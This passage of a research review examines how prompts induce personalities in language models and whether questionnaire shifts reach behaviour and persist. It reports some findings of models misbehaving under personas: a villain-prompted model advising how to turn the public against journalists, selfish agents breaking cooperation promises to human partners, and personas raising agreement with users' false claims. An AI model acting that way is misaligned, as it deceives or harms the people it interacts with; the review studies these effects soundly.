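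Even unused questions from the same test can be very similar to the ones used, so a stronger version of the experiment would induce a type with MBTI questions and measure the result with a Big Five questionnaire or a conversation. Researchers could also replace the target type with a pattern that fits no type, with extraverted answers about work and introverted ones about leisure. If models picked up this pattern just as easily, their success on the real types would be little evidence of a change in personality.

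### What "Western" and "Eastern" stand for

Any difference between the answers of Western and Eastern models must come from something that varies with the location of a company's headquarters, since location can't affect the answers directly. There are several possible causes.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | Give every model the same contexts and questions in English and in Chinese |
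| Text used in the first stage of training | Apply the same later training to base models from both regions |
| Later training | Compare several tuned versions of one base model, including versions from both regions |
| Size and age | Match the models by number of weights and release date |
| Habits of one company | Treat companies, not models, as the independent cases |

The last control matters because models from one company usually share data and training methods, so five models from two companies are closer to two independent cases than to five.

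Kao and Volkova's results show how much models can differ within one region. All six models came from American or French companies, yet the average gap was 3.50 points for the three most responsive and 2.17 for the other three. Someone who happened to compare these two groups would see a clear split that had nothing to do with East and West. Chittem and colleagues' wrong-way shifts also came from American models, although those shifts may not have been real personality changes.

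There is also evidence that some Eastern models respond to personality prompts. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports match rates for MBTI types induced in Llama and in Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rates are mostly high for both, with many at or near 100%. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment*, found that prompts describing honest, agreeable or conscientious characters changed the moral choices of Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 (2023), as well as those of GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). These two exceptions don't refute a claim about "most" Eastern models, but they make it unlikely that anything shared by all of them prevents change.

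A regional difference might also disappear in newer models. The tests by Serapio-García, Chittem, Kao and their colleagues cover models from 2022 to 2025. A post on the forum LessWrong, *models differ in identity propensities*, includes two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5, but they rate possible identities instead of taking on a personality.

### When a stronger context backfires

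Wu and colleagues' most surprising finding is the reversal at 100% intensity. If examples simply add up as evidence about who is speaking, more of them should never push a model away from the target. Something else must have changed, either in the model's response or in how the test recorded it.

Refusals could make a model seem to move away from the target personality when it hasn't. Suppose a test has 20 questions about extraversion, and a model gives the extraverted answer to 11 of them by default. Under the strongest context for making it introverted, the model declines to answer 12 questions and gives the introverted answer to the other 8. If the scoring program counts every reply that isn't introverted as extraverted, the extraversion count rises from 11 to 12. The model would appear to have become more extraverted, even though every answer it gave was introverted. Counting refusals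 and unreadable replies separately would reveal the error.

The position of the answers could have a similar effect. If the target's answer is always option A in the examples, a model may learn to choose A. When A is the opposite answer in the test, copying the position looks like a reversal, and this copying becomes stronger as the examples become more uniform. Randomizing the order of the options in both the examples and the test removes the problem.

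A real reversal could happen if the model treats the context as an attempt to manipulate it. Bayes' rule shows why this might happen only at the highest intensity. Suppose a real introvert gives the introverted answer nine times in ten, while someone trying to manipulate the model gives it every time. Twenty introverted answers in a row are then (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, times as likely to come from a manipulator as from a real introvert. If the odds of manipulation were 1 to 5 before the examples, they would be 8.2 to 5 afterwards, a probability of 62%. A single extraverted answer among the 20 would rule out this kind of manipulation.

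If this explanation is right, 19 introverted answers out of 20 should work better than 20 out of 20. The reversal should also weaken if the context begins with a harmless reason for the request, such as a novelist needing a consistent character. If neither change makes a difference, and refusals and answer positions don't explain the result, researchers would have to look for another cause in the models' training.

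## Whether an induced personality reaches behaviour

A changed questionnaire score may show only that the model understood its instructions. If the context describes someone who is "extremely talkative" and the test then presents the statement "Don't talk a lot", anyone who has read the description knows which answer fits. This objection applies to many of the large score shifts in larger models, because the prompts consisted of trait adjectives and the questionnaires are full of statements that mean nearly the same thing as those adjectives.

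Researchers can ask the model how a stranger with the same description would answer. This helps to tell resistance from inability, and it shows how much of a shift in the model's own scores reading comprehension could explain. If extraversion comes out at 4.8 for both the stranger and the model itself, the first-person test has measured only reading comprehension.

### Evidence that would answer the objection

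To get further, researchers have to measure something that the description doesn't already contain.

| Evidence | Invented example | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A task that doesn't mention the trait | A "careless" agent picks its next job from a list. | The task may still be an obvious illustration of the trait. |
| Blind raters | Someone who hasn't seen the description rates the speaker in a conversation. | Only the wording may have changed. |
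| A choice with consequences | A "selfish" agent breaks a promise, and its partner loses points. | The description may have asked for exactly that choice. |

The description stays in the context during all these tests, so the model can always work out what such a person would do. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because on the character view, a character who reliably acts as described has that personality, however the model arrives at the actions.

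If a model told to be outgoing accepts more of a user's false claims, that is good evidence that the description changed more than a few obvious answers, because the instruction didn't ask for this behaviour. Careless mistakes by a model told to be careless are weaker evidence, because the model is doing what it was told. The further the task is from the description, the stronger the evidence.

### A change in answers without a change in conduct

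In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues first tested whether the default profiles of 12 instruction-tuned models predicted their behaviour. Besides the card game and the conformity task, they used a test of social bias, in which the model pairs names from different social groups with good or bad words, and two tests of honesty based on the model's confidence in its own answers. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction predicted by research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure for the largest Qwen model was higher, at 82%.

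Han and colleagues then gave the models descriptions of an agreeable or a self-controlled person, using three prompt formats from earlier studies. An agreeable character should give way to other people's opinions more often, and a self-controlled one should take fewer risks with the cards. The researchers tested whether they could tell from the scores alone that a model had been given a description. In their main result, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a description was present by about 52 (e to the power of the coefficient, 3.95). The same increase in conformity multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03).

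The conformity coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three formats, and the largest value was statistically significant. The coefficients for risk-taking were all too small to distinguish from zero.

This is the clearest evidence that a model's answers can change while its behaviour hardly does, but it covers only two pairs of trait and task. Han and colleagues chose those tasks because they had produced the most counterintuitive results without a persona, so a persona might have had more effect on other tasks. The analysis also pools all 12 models. If the agreeable description made half of them more conformist and half less, the average change would be close to zero even though every model had changed. An agreeable person can also keep a moral opinion when a stranger disagrees, so conformity may be a poor measure of agreeableness.

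### Social-desirability bias

People often give questionnaire answers that make them look good, a tendency called social-desirability bias. The usual default profile of language models seems to show the same bias. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models averaged 4.24 to 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 in a human sample, and 1.96 to 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up this bias from their training data.

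High scores don't prove bias, though. Assistants are polite and even-tempered in most conversations, so a high agreeableness score might be accurate. Showing bias requires comparing a model's self-reports with its behaviour.

If the bias is real, it could produce an apparent change of personality. Suppose a model's answers give it an agreeableness score of 4.6, but it acts like a person who would score 3.8. A description that only removed the bias from its answers would lower its score by 0.8 without affecting its behaviour. A description of a kind or self-controlled person could instead make the answers more flattering. Both descriptions in Han and colleagues' experiment were of admirable people, which may partly explain why only the answers changed.

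### Speaking as Voldemort

*PersonaScope*, a set of tests that Berczi, Kim and colleagues published in June 2026, mostly uses villains, which are unflattering roles to play. The characters were Voldemort, Darth Vader and Stalin, with Marie Curie as a harmless control. The main models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

PersonaScope has 30 test items, and GPT-4.1 acts as the judge of the replies. The results feed two measures:

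- Persona-Adoption Depth (PAD) is how fully the model identifies as the character. One item asks the model to step out of any role and say who it is "as the language model you actually are". A reply of "I am Lord Voldemort" raises the score.
- Value Drift (VD) is how far the model's behaviour moves towards harm. Five of its six components measure refusals of harmful requests or scores on tests of good values. The sixth checks whether a character claims knowledge it couldn't have, such as Voldemort's expertise in the programming language Python.

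Most combinations of model, character and method had a high PAD and a low VD. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort whether it had read 32 biographical examples or a two-sentence system prompt. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it declined to help after reading the examples, while with the system prompt it advised turning the public against them. The biographical examples may have identified the character without giving the model much evidence of what he would agree to do.

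PersonaScope therefore doesn't rule out that context can affect behaviour. The Voldemort system prompt produced a high VD in both GPT-4.1 and Llama. Claude resisted at an earlier stage, with a PAD of 0.35 under that kind of prompt, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Claude rarely refused the identity questions, but often answered them as an assistant.

A low VD is also hard to interpret, because the measure counts only movement towards harm. Curie is a harmless character, so she scores close to zero however completely a model adopts her. When a model playing a villain refuses a dangerous request, the reason may only be that safety training overrides every character on such requests. Testing harmless choices, such as whether a miserly character lends a friend money, would be more informative.

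Berczi and colleagues acknowledge that wording had a large effect. When they replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which the Voldemort persona explained away anachronisms in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Most combinations had only eight samples per item. One of the tested models also served as the judge, although a second judge supported the main results.

A reader of the post questioned a different finding, that a system prompt can create a character as deep as one created by retraining. The reader cited work in which retrained characters did much better against adversarial prompts, and asked whether the models being larger explained the discrepancy. This is a reasonable doubt about how robust a prompted character is, but it doesn't affect the gap between how a model talks and how it acts.

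### Choosing what to do next

Villains are an extreme case, and an ordinary trait might show up more easily in ordinary decisions. Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, tested this with office schedules. They were developing decoy agents that needed to imitate human workers plausibly to waste a hacker's time.

Each agent received a short description, such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public", followed by the time and a to-do list. It picked one task, received the updated list and picked again until it had finished everything. Newsham and Prince ran 500 schedules for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, and for a baseline with no description. The table shows how much the agents rearranged the list, from 0 (the original order) to 1 (the most rearrangement).

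| Description | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| High conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Low conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| High extraversion | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Low extraversion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low neuroticism | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's changes also fit the induced personalities. The conscientious agent moved work tasks forward, while the unconscientious one preferred personal time, reading and social media. The extraverted agent put meetings and calls early, and the introverted one chose solitary activities.

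Some of the rearrangement was probably unrelated to the particular trait described. Even a description of a calm person raised GPT-4o's score from 0.25 to 0.46, so any description at all may make the model rearrange the list more. GPT-3.5 Turbo rearranged most of the list without a description and had little room to do more, so its small changes are not good evidence of resistance.

The prompt never told the agents to favour tasks that suited their personality, so this is a change in behaviour. The change is modest, because "Work" and "Social Media" are obvious cues for a diligent or lazy character, and every agent had to finish every task. Letting the agents skip tasks would show whether the careless one left the work undone.

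### Cooperating and keeping promises

In a game, a player's choices affect its score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Sakai and colleagues used, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each model played 100 ten-round games against each of five fixed strategies, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

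The researchers first told each model its own default Big Five scores. They didn't ask for any change of personality, but all three models cooperated more than they had without the scores. Mentioning a high agreeableness score may have acted as a hint to cooperate. The effect of an induced trait should therefore be measured against a prompt that includes the default scores, rather than one without scores.

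Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their defaults. Agreeableness had the largest effect on cooperation in every model, and the other traits had little effect. Cooperating more could lower a player's score. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who always cooperates earns nothing in ten rounds, whereas one who always defects earns 10 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated more with this opponent after reading its personality scores. The newer models were more selective about whom they cooperated with.

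*How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026), a press account of the study, quotes the researchers as finding no "clearly exploitative behavior" even when they manipulated the traits. The researchers suggest that safety training may discourage such behaviour.

The behaviour in the game is also close to the personality description, since cooperativeness is part of agreeableness. If the prompt labels the moves "cooperate" and "defect", a model could pick the move whose name matches the description without considering the payoffs. Calling the moves "J" and "K" would rule that out.

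*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,152 participants in which language-model agents played a similar game with people. Each agent had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona and exchanged messages with its partner before each choice. All three kinds of agent often agreed to cooperate. The cooperative agents then kept their promises, while the fair ones broke them occasionally and the selfish ones often.

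The agents made similar promises but acted differently, which is the reverse of the most common PersonaScope result. A rater who saw only whether they had promised to cooperate could have missed the personas altogether. However, the personas specified motives rather than traits. The selfish agent's aim was to maximise its own interest, and defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, so breaking the promise was close to following an instruction.

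### Test scores and users' mistakes

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, put personality descriptions before standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. Descriptions of low conscientiousness had the largest effect. They lowered scores on the safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points in the three models whose results the paper discusses, and also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

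Much of the drop in scores may come from the model simply following instructions. The prompt told it to respond in a way that matched a description, which included "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", and such a person would give wrong answers. Some of the drop also isn't clearly a loss of safety. One of the tests, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a lower score there would normally count as safer.

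When Fitz and colleagues asked for low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and high neuroticism together, scores on everyday moral questions fell by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 for Llama 3 70B, but both models' MMLU scores fell by less than 3. This result is harder to explain, because if a careless character gets facts wrong, one who is also hostile and anxious should too. The effect may depend more on the exact mix of adjectives than on the trait they represent.

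Extraversion is a better test of transfer, because being outgoing doesn't obviously involve getting facts wrong. Descriptions of a highly extraverted person lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3. They had little effect on general knowledge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, found a similar pattern in one of two models. They rewrote false claims from TruthfulQA as confident statements by a user and counted how often the model agreed. The table shows how many of 20 claims each model accepted.

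| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| Extraverted | 3 | 10 |
| Open | 3 | 9 |
| Neurotic | 4 | 9 |
| Conscientious | 3 | 8 |
| Agreeable | 3 | 7 |
| Sceptical | 3 | 1 |

The personas did change Claude's answers about itself. On a ten-item questionnaire, its extraversion rose from 3 to 5 under the extraverted persona, and its agreeableness fell from 4 to 2.5 under the sceptical one. But its agreement with false claims stayed at three out of 20 under both. Han and colleagues reported the same gap between answers and behaviour, and this result shows it in a newer model.

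Nova Lite seems to have behaved differently under the personas, but the evidence is weak. The extraverted persona added only four claims, and a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time if the persona had no effect (p = 0.17). Zhang and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison, because all five Big Five personas raised the rate. They put the probability of that happening by chance at 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. This calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they share one baseline. If Nova happened to do unusually well on the 20 baseline claims, all five personas would look worse by comparison.

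The sceptical persona had the largest effect on Nova, but its prompt included an instruction not to accept claims at face value. That instruction is about the task itself, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of personality.

Agreeableness, the trait that sounds most likely to make a model give in, made Nova give in on only one more claim in 20. Han and colleagues' null result for agreeableness and conformity may therefore be partly due to the trait they chose.

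### One description in different situations

A personality description that affects a model strongly in one task and weakly in another hasn't necessarily failed, since people also act differently at a party and in a dispute. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* examined this in GPT-5.2. The model played a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, with or without a high level of one Big Five trait, and with an emotional style, a rational style or no set style. A second model then rated the resulting conversations, 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese.

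The role and the style often mattered more than the personality description. When the researchers varied the role in the English conversations, it accounted for about 42% of the variation in perceived openness, and the request to be open accounted for 25%. When they varied the style, an instruction to sound rational did more to make the model seem conscientious than a description of a conscientious person. Style accounted for 64% of the variation in perceived conscientiousness, and the request to be conscientious accounted for 7%.

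Neuroticism was the exception. When the role varied, the requested personality accounted for 93% of the variation in neuroticism. The salesperson role made the other requested personalities look alike, but a neurotic salesperson still stood out.

The experiment tested only requests for high levels of each trait. Agreeableness and conscientiousness may already have been near the top of the scale, which would have limited the effect of requesting them. The ratings also cover only manner, and an anxious salesperson might still offer the same refund as a calm one.

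*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) measured both manner and conduct. Agents with a personality description talked to agents without one in four settings: small talk, a refund dispute, a decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress.

Agreeable agents reached agreement in 90% of the conversations about the fire but only 20% of the refund disputes. Disagreeable agents did so in 70% and 0%, respectively. The description changed the agreement rate by 20 points in each setting, while the setting changed it by 70 points for both kinds of agent.

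The descriptions also affected how far agents compromised. In the refund dispute, agreeable agents eventually gave up more than 40% of their original demand, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. In the fire task, the two agents began with opposite rankings of five artworks, so an agent that fully adopted its partner's ranking would score 12 for movement. Agreeable agents scored about 6 or 7, roughly halfway, and disagreeable ones stayed below 3.

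The agreement rates call for caution because they may come from only ten conversations per condition. They are all multiples of 10%, and with samples that small, a 20-point gap would be a difference of two conversations. Some results also seem inconsistent. Anxious agents agreed in 90% of the fire conversations and calm ones in 30%, although anxiety had made agents less flexible in the refund dispute.

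The agents' wording varied much less across settings than their conduct did. Agreeable agents scored between 10.3 and 10.4 on a count of positive-emotion words in all four settings, even in the angry dispute, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. A language model's ratings of the conversations showed weaker personality differences in the dispute and the conversation about distress. But the model had information about the setting, so it may have rated the agents relative to what is normal there. Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the variation as adaptation to the situation, as in Whole Trait Theory. Comparing the agents with people in the same four settings would show whether the agents adapt as people do.

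### Answers, manner and conduct

The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies measured different layers and some used prompts that were closer to the measured behaviour than others.

| Study | What changed | How directly the prompt asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Answers, with little or no change in conduct | Indirectly |
| Berczi and colleagues | Manner in most cases, and conduct with some system prompts | Fairly directly for villains |
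| Newsham and Prince | Conduct: the order of tasks | Fairly directly |
| Sakai and colleagues | Conduct: cooperation | Directly for agreeableness |
| Wang and colleagues | Conduct: keeping promises | Very directly |
| Fitz and colleagues | Answers to knowledge and ethics questions | Very directly for carelessness, indirectly for extraversion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers in Claude; possibly conduct in Nova Lite | Very directly for the sceptic, indirectly for the other personas |
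| *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style* | Manner | Directly |
| Han, Kwon and Gratch | Manner and conduct, in what looks like a small sample | Directly |

Behaviour changed most reliably when the description nearly named the action. When the model had to infer the action from a broader trait, the effects were smaller and varied from model to model. The results for extraversion and false claims are the best evidence that a description can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but they are ambiguous because Zhang and colleagues' extraverted persona preferred "action over deliberation", which is close to an instruction to answer without thinking.

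Asking the model to predict a stranger's behaviour would help with these tasks too. If it predicted, in a separate conversation, that a selfish person would keep the money, but shared the money when playing that person, it would have understood the description without acting on it.

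## How stable default and induced personalities are

A model's questionnaire scores can change even when nobody has described a personality to it, for example when a researcher rewords or reorders the items. A profile that changes this way isn't fixed. But a change after a personality description may also be ordinary variation, so it is weak evidence that the description had an effect unless it is larger than the changes from rewording or reordering.

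### Comparing a shift with ordinary variation

To measure ordinary variation, a researcher can write several versions of a questionnaire that mean the same thing, run them all without a description, and take the standard deviation of the trait scores. Call this the spread. Then:

shift-to-spread ratio = (mean induced score − mean default score) / spread

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) measured how much the scores of three small open models spread across ten rewordings of each questionnaire. On a 50-item Big Five test scored from 0 to 100, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 75.0 for agreeableness, with a spread of 5.9, and 45.0 for neuroticism, with a spread of 18.1.

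Suppose a description lowered the model's agreeableness by 20 points and raised its neuroticism by 20. The ratio's size would be 3.4 for agreeableness (20/5.9) and 1.1 for neuroticism (20/18.1). If the scores follow a bell curve, switching from one randomly chosen wording to another, with no description, would raise neuroticism by at least 20 points about one time in five. It would lower agreeableness by at least 20 points in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

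Using more wordings makes the averages more precise, so it can show that the 20-point rise in neuroticism is real. But the description would still have had about as much effect as a typical change of wording. The fairest design tests the same wordings with and without the description and compares each pair.

A spread of 18.1 is about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Kao and Volkova found much larger gaps, of more than 3 points, between requests for high and low levels of a trait. Mistral 7B's gap of 0.78 in Serapio-García and colleagues' study is only slightly larger than the spread, although the comparison is rough because the models and questionnaires differ. Huang and colleagues' 2,500 variations of the Big Five Inventory allow a similar check for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

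### Changing the order of the questions

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents PERSIST, a set of stability tests, and applies it to 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion weights. The tests use the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

| What varied | How |
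|---|---|
| Question order | 250 random orders |
| Wording | 100 rewordings of each question |
| Persona | An ordinary assistant, a Buddhist monk, a teacher and clinical profiles such as an antisocial person |
| Reasoning | With or without written reasoning before the answer |
| Conversation history | With or without the earlier questions and answers in the context |

Even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on single questions, which were scored on a five-point scale. An answer that changes by one point in one run out of ten has a standard deviation of 0.3. Each trait score in the Big Five Inventory averages roughly nine questions, so its standard deviation would be only about 0.1 if the answers varied independently, or the full 0.3 if they all moved together. Either amount is small compared with the shifts of several points in the studies of larger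 models. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but the figure for the largest models is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

Smaller models' answers varied more. Tosato and colleagues point out that some of the larger models' apparent stability may be a ceiling effect, because those models also gave more extreme answers. Answers varied about as much when the researchers replaced items such as "Is depressed, blue" with equivalents such as "Focuses on negative aspects", so the variation doesn't seem to come from questions that make little sense for a program.

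Models usually answered less consistently when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, even though most of them became more confident in the individual words they produced. Tosato and colleagues think a model writes a different justification each time and then gives the answer that fits it. They ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6 instead of zero, so a chance difference early in the reasoning could lead to a different answer.

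Conversation history made models with fewer than 50 billion weights much less consistent but made the four larger models in that comparison more consistent. The reported p-value for the larger models is below 0.001, but a signed-rank test on four pairs can't give a value below 0.125. The calculation presumably counted each question separately, so it is weak evidence about large models in general.

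Question order mattered only when the history stayed in the context, where earlier answers could influence later ones. PERSIST's reordering effect is therefore evidence that context changes a model's answers, although nobody chose the direction of those changes.

The personas in PERSIST changed the average scores, and some also changed how much the scores varied. An induced personality can be more stable than the default, since the Buddhist monk persona's answers varied less than the ordinary assistant's. The persona with schizophrenia gave answers that varied more than the assistant's.

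### A stable baseline and large shifts after a divorce

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found much steadier default profiles. The researchers gave a Big Five questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, to four models and two agent systems, and collected 39,240 records. When the prompt described no situation, repeated tests gave nearly the same trait scores. The researchers then told each system it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job.

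Each trait was scored out of 60. After a divorce, GPT-4o mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its agreeableness by 5.6, while its neuroticism rose by 11.6, or nearly one point per item. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points after a new relationship or a marriage. Places affected GPT-4o mini less, typically lowering its conscientiousness by about 2 points. But in several places, the conscientiousness of AutoGen, an agent system built on the same model, fell by nearly 20 points.

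The prompt partly called for these changes by instructing the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and stating that the place and event might influence its reactions. It also included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which may have kept the new scores closer to the default. A passing mention of a divorce without this prompt could therefore have a larger or smaller effect.

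Yu and colleagues conclude that models often react much more strongly to life events than people do, but their figures don't support a precise comparison. Their average coefficient for Claude after a divorce is 0.071, which is hard to reconcile with the drops of more than 12 points they report for the same model.

Yu and colleagues found a stable baseline and PERSIST found instability, but the results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues repeated the test in the same situation at a temperature of 0.2 and looked at whole traits instead of single questions. Some of the stability also came from their method, because they averaged several runs and reran trials whose results disagreed too much. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.67 for GPT-4o mini to 0.96 for Gemini, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs.

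Personality scores don't always stay stable when a test is repeated. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that scores changed greatly between repeated measurements and depended strongly on how the questions were phrased.

Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini explicit trait levels before describing the situation. Describing a divorce then lowered its extraversion by 3.3 points when the requested level was high and raised it by 0.7 when the requested level was low, compared with a drop of 10.3 when they requested no personality. The explicit levels seem to have made the profile more resistant to the event. But some of the changes may be movement away from the ends of the scale. After the divorce, for example, neuroticism rose by up to 6.2 points from a low starting level and fell by 2.7 from a high one.

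### Earlier answers as context

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared repeating the test with making small changes to it. They gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire three times and counted the items that received the same score every time. They did this both with each item in a separate request and with all earlier items and answers in the context.

| Model | Same test repeated, no history | Options reordered, no history | Options reordered, with history |
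|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 12% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 45% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 37% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 24% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 54% | 67% |

When the order of the options changed, Llama 3.1 8B's three answers agreed only slightly more often than the 4% expected from random choices among five options. Repeating the test with the options in the same order would have made its profile look perfectly stable.

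History improved agreement for every model in this comparison, but when Sandhan and colleagues reworded the items, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's agreement from 55% to 51%. That drop fits PERSIST's result for small models. History also changed the profiles, most for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, so a more consistent profile wasn't necessarily closer to the default.

A model may answer consistently because it copies its earlier answers. To test for this, Sandhan and colleagues replaced all the answers in the history with option C, the neutral one, which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then chose C every time. The two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, and the researchers conclude that these models also draw on an intrinsic personality. The GPT models may instead have been better at treating each item as a new question. Either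 way, a model's earlier answers can override its default profile even when the context doesn't describe a person.

### Drift in an ordinary conversation

*Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) tested whether ordinary dialogue can change a chatbot's personality. GPT-4o mini played a user with one of 100 exaggerated personalities, such as someone who distrusts everyone's motives. The chatbot was one of seven models and was given a helper's role but no personality. It took a Big Five questionnaire before the conversation and again after each side had taken ten turns. Each of the seven models had 1,000 conversations.

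The chatbots' personality scores tended to move towards the user's. The correlation between the user's score and the change in the chatbot's score averaged 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness, 0.31 for extraversion and 0.27 for imagination, and was weakest for emotional stability. Even the correlation for agreeableness accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the shifts. Chatbots also changed in ways that weren't imitation, tending to become more agreeable with emotionally unstable users, as a patient customer service worker might.

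Xing and colleagues could also predict up to 64% of the variation in a trait's shifts from 31 features of the conversations and models. The chatbot's starting scores were the most useful features. Measurement noise would produce some of this effect, because an unusually high first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But noise is a poor explanation for the correlations with the user's personality, because the researchers assigned the users' personalities at random.

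In longer conversations with Mistral Small 3, the model's extraversion and emotional stability settled within five turns, while its conscientiousness kept changing for up to ten. Telling GPT-4o mini to keep its default personality did not significantly reduce the drift, but telling it to imitate the user increased it. Xing and colleagues take this to mean that adaptation is deeply embedded in the model. But the instruction to keep the default personality never described that personality, so the model had to infer what to preserve.

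The drift may be smaller with real users. When GPT-4o mini answered the questionnaire after reading 600 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, the standard deviation of the shifts in agreeableness was 3.9 points on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 5.6 in the simulations. For emotional stability, it was 1.8, compared with 5.5. The users hadn't taken a personality test, so GPT-4o mini estimated their traits from the same conversations, which makes the match between their traits and the chatbot's less convincing.

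### How long an induced personality lasts

If conversation can change a default profile, it might also weaken an induced one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested this with system prompts that specified a character, a language, an answer format or some other instruction. Two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talked for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and checked whether the reply still followed the instruction. For example, they asked a chatbot told to speak French what it would do as a tourist in London, and checked whether it answered in French.

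Llama 2 Chat 70B and GPT-3.5 both followed their instructions less closely as the conversation went on. Llama 2 also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a smaller version of Llama 2, the weight on the system prompt dropped sharply with each new turn. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Both chatbots date from 2023, so current models may decline at a different rate.

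In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. These symptoms aren't Big Five traits, but they can be measured with a standard questionnaire, scored here from 0 to 36. In separate conversations, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in self-reports, while the choice among three equivalent prompts accounted for only 0.5%.

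The shift-to-spread ratio supports a more cautious reading of the same results. The default score averaged 14.7, with a standard deviation of 4.45 across models and runs. The high persona averaged 29.0, a ratio of 3.2, and the moderate persona averaged 18.5, a ratio of 0.9. The moderate prompt may have worked well, but its target was too close to the default for a good test.

The models then talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the high persona's self-reported score rose by 0.2 points. Three language models also rated the conversations as observers, without seeing the persona prompts, and their ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The ratings of GPT-5.1's high persona fell the most, by 5.5 points, and those of Claude's fell by 1.6. In the separate conversations, the observers' ratings of the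 high and default conditions had differed by about 18 points, so the high persona lost on average roughly a fifth of its effect on the ratings.

This fading would not have been visible from the questionnaire alone. The persona description was still in the context, so the models could keep giving matching answers while their conversation became more ordinary. The true decline may also be steeper than the ratings show, because the observers rated all the turns so far, including the early ones. But the observers agreed less as the conversations grew longer, and a neutral partner's simple questions may have given the models fewer reasons to show their symptoms.

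### Removing the description

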